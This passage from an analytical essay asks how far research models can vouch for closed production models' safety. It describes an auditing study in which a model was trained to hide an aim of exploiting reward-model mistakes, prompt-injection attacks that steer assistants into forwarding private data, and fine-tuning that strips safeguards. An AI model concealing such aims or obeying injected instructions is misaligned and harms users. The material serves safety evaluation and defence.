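so a result of zero would not be surprising. For third-person sampling, the same calculation gives $0.886^{100}$, or about six in a million. That difference needs another explanation, and the two models differ in several ways:

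| Component | Original | Llama version | Could the change explain the lower rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Yes |
| Training after the documents | Fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning | DPO | Yes |
| Format of the documents | A short tag before each one | No tag | Probably not, since the tag was there to prevent leaks |
| What counted as a success | Information about the mistakes | Any mention of reward models | Probably not, since this is easier to satisfy |

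Both techniques worked on the Llama model until the last stage of training, which taught it to keep the aim hidden, so Llama is not immune to them. That last stage probably generalized to more situations in Llama than in Haiku, but the cause could be DPO, Llama itself, or the particular examples used.

Comparing the two models cannot show whether the base model or the training method caused the difference, because both changed together. Anthropic could test this by training Haiku with DPO. If third-person sampling still worked about 11% of the time, Llama would be the more likely cause, and if it stopped working, DPO would be. Anthropic could publish the resulting rate without releasing Haiku.

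The hidden aim may also be weaker in the Llama model. In another test, the researchers gave each model several news articles, one of which described a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. They attributed the preference sometimes to a reward model and sometimes to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that seeks high scores should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. Over training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in Haiku but only slightly in Llama, where the margins of error largely overlapped.

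The Llama version therefore supports the claim that this kind of training can give a model a hidden aim that extends beyond the trained examples. It does not confirm the success rates of the auditing techniques. An auditor who tested only the Llama version would wrongly conclude that third-person sampling was useless on Haiku. The Llama version also does not confirm that three out of four teams can find the aim, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not repeat the game.

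They did find a promising lead using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature was active both when the Llama model exploited the invented mistakes, for example by recommending films or quoting population figures, and when it processed the documents about them. The autoencoder came from the ordinary Llama model, whereas the autoencoder in the original game had also trained on the documents. Researchers may therefore be able to use existing tools on altered models, though nobody knows whether this feature would have led an auditing team to the answer.

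### An open counterpart to closed defences

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI assistant will process for a user. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, and the email contains an order to forward her private messages, a vulnerable assistant may obey it. OpenAI and Google have trained some of their closed models to resist prompt injection, but they have not released the weights, or the code and data researchers would need to repeat the training.

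Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta SecAlign*, built an open counterpart at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and added a separate place in the chat format for untrusted text. They then took ordinary requests that came with a piece of text, and inserted a second, unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the text. With 19,157 such examples, they used DPO to train the models to answer the user and ignore the inserted instruction:

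$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is an answer to the user's request and $y_l$ is an answer to the inserted instruction. The model being trained assigns them probabilities $p$, and the original model assigned them $p_0$. Training reduces $L$ by making $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely than they were in the original model. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, helps control how far the model moves from the original.

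The table shows how often attacks succeeded in four of the seven security tests. The first two use general requests, and the other two use assistants that can operate software tools.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 93.8% | 1.4% | 0% | 19.7% | 57.2% |
| SEP | 88.4% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 27.6% | 54.3% |
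| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% | 22.7% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| AgentDojo | 14.1% | 2.1% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 27.9% |

The training did little harm to the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 86.3% to 85.9%.

The first two columns show convincingly that the method worked against these attacks, because they share the same base model and tests. The comparison with commercial models is much less reliable. According to Chen and colleagues, the defences in the OpenAI and Google models cover only text that arrives from a software tool. To test them on ordinary documents, a researcher has to invent a tool that returns the document. This may be partly why attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 57.2% of the time on AlpacaFarm but 0.1% of the time on InjecAgent, where the text already comes from tools. The models also differ in training and probably in size, and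 OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture.

These attacks did not adapt to the target model, and Chen and colleagues suspected that adaptive attacks would succeed much more often. A later version of the paper cites work by Nasr, Carlini and others on stronger adaptive attacks that bypass prompt injection defences. Chen has since helped develop another defence, SecOPD, to reduce the success of adaptive injections.

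Google's researchers found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand, but this was too slow to keep up with new versions of the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated attackers they built, which try a malicious text, measure how close it came to working, and revise it. The researchers gave Gemini invented conversations containing a private detail, such as a passport number, and put the malicious text in an email or calendar entry. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini used a tool to send the detail to the attacker. The attackers did not know the detail in advance, and the researchers tested each finished text on 500 conversations that were not used to create it.

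In every scenario, at least one of three attack methods succeeded more than 70% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Chen and colleagues' fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 11.3% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks differ, and the model versions may too, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a low success rate with fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

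Google used its automated attacks to create training data for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues report that such training makes a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but is not a sufficient defence by itself. They tested the core model without the extra guardrails of the public service, so even Google's own measurements do not describe the system that people use.

Meta SecAlign supports the general claim that fine-tuning can teach a capable model to ignore simple injected instructions. It cannot confirm what Google reports about Gemini 2.5, because it uses a different method on a different base model. Outsiders could extend the comparison by testing Meta SecAlign with the kinds of attack that Shi and colleagues describe. With the weights, they could also use methods that calculate how each change to the malicious text affects the model's answer.

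Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how easily a substitution could change the result. Using an earlier version of their method, they replaced the training dataset with 50,000 examples from a more varied one. The success rate of attacks on SEP rose from 1.1% to 66.8%. They suspect that the new dataset's longer texts made the inserted instructions less prominent, which made the training cases too easy. A developer that replaces private training examples with public ones so that it can release a research model could likewise get a much weaker defence, even if it applies the method correctly.

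The choice of base model also matters. Among three undefended Llama models, the more capable ones were more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow all instructions better, including an attacker's. After training, all three were similarly secure. Shi and colleagues likewise found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack. A small research model might therefore look safe before training only because it is bad at following instructions.

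### Removing knowledge at different sizes

In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which it filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Roland and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering is highly effective at removing such information. Anthropic did not release the models, so outsiders cannot retrain them to see whether the information comes back.

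Other researchers can check the original claim with the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier researchers had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

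Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. A company that retrains an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove that safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues had to correct their multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant biology before they could trust these results. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

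A closed-book exam doesn't test whether a filtered model can use information supplied in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. A developer who cited the paper to show that a filtered production model was harmless would be ignoring these results, especially if the product could search the web.

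*Deep Ignorance* also failed to reproduce the success that Anthropic's alignment team had reported in a small-scale trial of training a model on false information about a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of their biology texts and mixed them into the last part of pretraining. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false texts often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the texts contradicted one another, and that even false biology helped the models guess better in the exam. Their result doesn't prove that Anthropic's was wrong, because the texts, the models and the scale were all different.

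*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge in a way that is hard to reverse. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's particular result, because O'Brien and colleagues used their own filter, covered only biology, and trained models far weaker than current products. They also note that no frontier developer that mentions filtering its pretraining data gives precise details of what it removed or how it measured success. Without those details, readers cannot tell how closely the public filter resembles a private one.

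A larger model might recover more of the missing knowledge from the text that remains. Roland and colleagues examined this when they tested GRAM, which confines dangerous knowledge to removable modules. They trained models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained filtered models of the same sizes for comparison. They increased the amount of training text with the size of the model and measured the remaining knowledge with a compute ratio:

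$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{removed}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Each $\ell$ is a model's average error in predicting text from the removed domain, and $L^{-1}$ converts an error into the number of training steps an ordinary model of the same size needs to reach it. A ratio of 0.6 means the model does as well as an ordinary one does 60% of the way through training. Lower ratios mean more complete removal.

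The ratio fell as the models grew, both for GRAM and for filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can also learn from ordinary text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects and so lose more when a subject is missing. For Anthropic's filtering result, this is a reason to expect filtering to work better in a large production model than in a small research model.

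However, the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Suppose a small model trains for 1,000 steps and has a ratio of 0.6, while a large model trains for 10,000 steps and has a ratio of 0.4. The large model has lost more relative to its size, but it may still predict virology text better than the small one. Roland and colleagues confirm that the larger models remain better, in absolute terms, at the subjects removed from them. Someone worried about misuse cares about absolute ability, so they should find the trend less reassuring than it first appears.

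The same caution applies to retraining. Larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge, but the researchers retrained models of every size on the same half a million tokens. They expected this to affect larger models less, because it is a smaller share of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text.

The evidence is most limited for the largest models tested, which are closest in size to a real product. Roland and colleagues trained each model below 2 billion parameters three times, but trained the 2 and 5 billion parameter models only once. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology knowledge it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to an interaction between the model's size and its training settings. They have not tested whether the trends continue at frontier scale. The results support a claim about the method at small sizes,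 but they provide no evidence about how much Claude knows, because Anthropic's production models do not use GRAM.

### How to test a substitute

A developer has both its research model and its production model, so it can test how well one represents the other. It should choose the tests, scoring method and number of samples in advance, then test both models before and after applying the safety method. This gives four results, like those in the example at the start of this section. Rare outcomes take many samples to detect. If an auditing technique succeeds 1.2% of the time, a tester needs about 250 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

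Adaptive attacks should adjust to each model separately, with the same number of attempts on each. The developer should also try the attacks that worked on the research model, unchanged, on the production model. Outsiders can do this too if the provider offers an API and permits such testing. It is one of the most useful things they can do with a research model, because a success would be direct evidence of a weakness in the production system. A failure would show much less, because the attack may have been too specific to the research model.

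The developer should publish the results for both models. Outsiders can then repeat the tests on the research model. If their results match the developer's, they have some reason to trust the developer's results for the production model, which came from the same tests. The developer could still have made a mistake or left out an unfavourable result, but readers would have less to take on trust.

If the production model is much larger than the research model, the developer should apply the method to at least three sizes from one family of models, because size can affect a result in either direction, as the Llama and GRAM experiments show. The developer should report both absolute and relative results. It should also repeat the training at the largest size its budget allows, so that one unusual run does not distort the trend. A steady trend up to 70 billion parameters makes a claim about a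 400-billion-parameter model more believable, but does not replace measuring that model.

The developer also needs to list everything that changed, as in the table for the auditing game. This includes the base model, the training data, the algorithm, the chat format, the filters and how answers are marked. If the two models give different results, the developer can change one of these at a time on the production model and publish what happens. Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model, so the difference will stay unexplained unless the developer runs them.

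Finally, the developer should state which claim the release supports. For example, anyone can download Meta SecAlign and check that training cut the success rate of the SEP attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 88.4% to 4.8%. But showing that a company's own assistant resists prompt injection requires testing that assistant with the filters its customers have. If only the company's staff can run those tests, the company should say so next to the result.

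## Judge a developer's reasons for withholding a checkpoint

A reviewer, journalist or official who asks for a checkpoint may hear only that the company can't release it. Published explanations are usually short, and few concern a particular checkpoint.

In the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for leaving out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing time, the training method and the construction of the dataset. It didn't say which reason applied to which detail, so readers could not tell whether it withheld the dataset details, for example, for safety or for commercial advantage. Bloomberg gave a more specific reason for withholding BloombergGPT the same year, saying that outsiders might extract its paid archive from the model. A reader can test that reason by asking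 how much of the archive anyone could extract.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a more general reason, that developers lose control of weights once they are public (reported in Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). This is true of every open release, including harmless ones, so the developer still has to explain what makes a particular checkpoint dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that waits can still release the weights later. That is a good reason to wait while testing continues, but a developer that relies on it should be able to name the test results that would end the wait.

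Researchers who report a safety result on a closed model often give no reason for withholding the weights. Readers can't infer a motive from that, because the company may have a contract that forbids release, or nobody may have asked its lawyers.

### Commercial interest on both sides

Critics suspect that some companies present a commercial choice as a necessity. Axios notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that such scrutiny could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition.

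In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July, a coalition of technology companies argues against early restrictions on open models. The signatories accept that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace or reverse, but warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Google and OpenAI both signed, although they keep the weights of their leading models private. A reviewer could reasonably ask either company how outsiders could detect such failures in its own models.

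Anthropic did not sign the letter. AI Central's commentary *Cui Bono* reports that the company's silence led to accusations that it wanted restrictions for commercial reasons. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. AI Central points out that the measures he proposed instead, including action against distillation and tighter controls on chip exports, suit Anthropic's business. But many of the signatories also stand to benefit from more open models, because they sell chips, hosting or software. A company's financial interest in a policy is a reason to check its argument, but the argument may still be right.

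### The retired Grok models

Competition should matter less once a company has replaced a model, so critics point to Elon Musk's xAI, which has released two older versions of its Grok model and promised a third.

| Model | Date | What xAI released | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | Weights from the end of pretraining | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2, also called Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | Weights after further training | xAI's own licence |
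| Grok 3 | Promised for about February 2026 | Nothing by mid-July 2026 | None published |

Grok-1 is a weak precedent because most safety results concern models tuned for conversation, and xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a raw checkpoint without that tuning.

Grok 2 is a much better example. xAI's model card, *Grok 2*, describes it as a post-trained model that the company trained and used in 2024. The download is about 500 gigabytes, and running the model requires eight GPUs. The European Open Source AI Index found no base weights, training code, paper or information about the data. xAI released a retired production model but kept most of its training recipe private.

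The licence shows how xAI handled two of the usual objections. To address distillation, the November 2025 version (xAI, 2025) allows research but prohibits using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. Under another clause, however, the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs, so it is unclear how much protection xAI has. The licence also makes users responsible for clearing any copyright in the material. This does not settle whose text the weights contain, and a company with stricter data contracts might not be able to do the same. Researchers also have less security than under Apache 2.0, because xAI can revoke its licence.

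In August 2025, Musk said that xAI would open source Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he repeated the promise in February 2026. In July 2026, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* found no sign of the model. A reviewer should therefore give a promised release little weight until the files are available.

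Developers answer that an old model can still reveal methods they use today. This is plausible, but it depends on the model. OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues publish the widths of only its retired models, treating retirement as a reason to disclose more. Retirement does much less to solve a privacy problem, because a patient's letter is just as private in a retired model as in a current one.

### K2 Horizon and models planned for release

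K2 Horizon is the critics' other main example. MBZUAI (2026), the K2 Team's university, launched the six models on 3 September 2026 and described them as fully open, with weights, code, training data and methods. Hector Liu, who directs the team's Silicon Valley laboratory, said developers could use the release to "verify every claim we make along the way."

At launch, the card for the largest model, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as coming later, while the card for the 7-billion-parameter model, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, listed its intermediate checkpoints as already released. Where the team can't redistribute a dataset, it describes how it built the data. This is still far more than most developers publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that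 none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Defenders of closed models reply that the K2 Team planned to release everything from the start, so it could choose data and components to suit, whereas a company with a finished model can't go back and choose again. This is a fair reply about an existing checkpoint, but it is less convincing about the next safety study, because the company can choose a releasable base model before the study begins. K2 Horizon also shows that a developer can publish at least most of its training data for a large model, although doing so costs millions of dollars in computing.

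*Position* (2025) proposes a smaller obligation. Leading developers would have to release small "analog" versions of their models after a delay, on the grounds that findings transfer reliably between model sizes. Some findings do transfer, but the Llama version of Anthropic's auditing game shows that others don't.

### Unpublished safety research

Some researchers complain that companies withhold safety findings as well as weights. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from an online forum, uses the term "safety hoarding" for delaying important safety research for commercial gain. For example, a company might withhold research so that customers think only its models are safe. It might also hide a technique that it considers too expensive to use, because people might ask why it wasn't using it.

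The essay relies mostly on personal accounts, which conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it did publish most of its research on existential risk, but Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing such work. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become cautious about results that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, under which teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort.

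The essay states with confidence that companies keep some safety research private, but its explanation of why is much more tentative. It suggests that lack of time and small, incremental results probably explain most of the unpublished work. It also describes some secrecy as justified, for example when a jailbreak still works on a public model.

A company that withholds a checkpoint but publishes its safety method has not hoarded the method. The larger concern for a reviewer is that the company may publish favourable results more readily than failures, which would make its models look safer than they are. The reviewer can ask how many other attacks and tests the company ran on the same checkpoint, and whether it published all the results. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could check the answer against internal records, which is close to what the essay recommends.

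### A trade of antitrust protection for open weights

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a way to make open releases more dependable, in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Leading American companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking penalties for collusion. Under the proposal, any company that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks.

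The proposal is mainly about competition with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that American companies release open models too irregularly for other businesses to plan around, and that they keep even old models closed partly because they fear distillation. Under the proposal, each release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer acknowledge that few models may meet all three conditions.

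The main objections are to the safe harbour, and officials have raised them about the companies' request, not this particular trade. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

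Just Security agrees with the companies on one point, arguing that the law is too unclear for their lawyers to let researchers contact competitors about security. If Kanter is right instead, the safe harbour offers companies little, and they have little reason to accept a duty to release models in return.

The trade would also help safety research less than it might seem, because a company could meet its obligation by releasing a related open model like gpt-oss and still keep every safety checkpoint private.

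### Questions for each reason

A reviewer should first ask which parts of the work each reason covers. For example, a secret architecture may prevent a company from publishing weights, but it doesn't explain why the training examples are missing.

| Question for the developer | Evidence that the reason applies | What the developer can still release or allow | Answer that should raise doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
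| Secret design: does a current or planned product use it? | An unpublished architecture that is still in use | The method on an open model; testing under a confidentiality agreement | "It's proprietary", about a design built from published parts in ordinary sizes |
| Private data: how much can outsiders recover? | Extraction rates from the weights, with filters off and after further fine-tuning | A research model without the data; testing on the developer's premises | A low rate measured only on the public service |
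| Rights: which term forbids release? | The clause, or a refusal from the owner | Code, and any data or adapter that the term doesn't cover | "Licensing reasons", with no clause and no request for permission |
| Cost: which stage of training must the team repeat? | An estimate in GPU-hours for that stage | A smaller model, or the method on someone else's open model | The cost of pretraining, when the method only needs fine-tuning |
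| Misuse: what could people do after removing the safeguards? | Tests on a copy trained not to refuse, compared with existing open models | A model without the dangerous knowledge; testing by selected experts | "Weights can't be recalled", with no test of what this model adds |

Some of this evidence will be confidential. The developer could show a contract to an outside lawyer, or its extraction results to a regulator, and let them report whether the evidence supports the reason. If the developer won't let anyone check, the reviewer can report that it gave a reason nobody outside the company has confirmed.

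### Applying the questions to a robustness claim

Suppose a company reports that fine-tuning cut the success rate of prompt injections against its customer-service model from 40% to 2%. The company says it can't release the checkpoint because the architecture is secret. It also says a research model would cost too much.

When the reviewer asks about the architecture, the company explains that its next product will use the same unpublished design. That is a good reason not to put the weights online, but outside testers could still work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, with the filters off and enough time to develop new attacks.

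The objection about cost is easy to check. Suppose the company used 20,000 training examples of about 1,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the usual rule gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (20 \times 10^6) = 9.6 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. At the planning speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, that is 40 minutes on one H100, or $3 at $4.50 an hour. Even if the real run took a hundred times as long, it would cost only $300. Staff time would cost more, but the company can't reasonably blame the price of computing.

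The company might also refuse to publish its attack prompts. This is reasonable for attacks that still work on a product in use, but less so for attacks that no longer work on any. If the company releases an open model trained with the same method, outsiders can develop their own attacks on that model and, where the company permits it, try them on the real assistant. Until outside testers have examined the original checkpoint, the reviewer should describe the 2% as the company's own measurement.

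### Applying the questions to an unlearning claim

Suppose a company says it has made a medical model forget 4,000 patients' letters. It won't release the checkpoint because the weights might reveal private data.

The reviewer should ask whose data the checkpoint might reveal. If the company means the 4,000 letters, its reason for withholding the checkpoint contradicts its claim that the model has forgotten them, because a model that has really forgotten them can't reveal them. If it means other patients' letters that remain in the training data, the reason and the claim are consistent, and the reviewer can ask for the extraction rate on those letters.

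The next question is how the company tested the forgetting. A model can refuse to give information it still holds, so "The model now declines to discuss these patients" is a poor answer. In a better test, based on Deeb and Roger's design, the company retrains a copy on 3,200 of the letters and tries to recover details from the other 800, then does the same with a model that was never trained on any of the letters. The second model shows how much anyone could guess, since letters from one clinic may share wording and common diagnoses. If neither model reproduces a private detail from any of the 800 letters, the true rate for this attack could still be about 0.4%, or 15 of the 4,000 letters.

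Selected testers could repeat this on the company's premises and compare the checkpoints from before and after unlearning. The company shouldn't publish those two checkpoints together because of the attack by Wu and colleagues.

The company can still let outsiders test its unlearning method. It could fine-tune an open model on invented letters, apply the method and release the model from before and after unlearning, since the letters describe no real patients. If outsiders recovered the invented letters, they would have good reason to doubt the method. If they failed, the method would look more credible for text learned in fine-tuning, but this would be weaker evidence about the real letters if the production model had learned them in pretraining.
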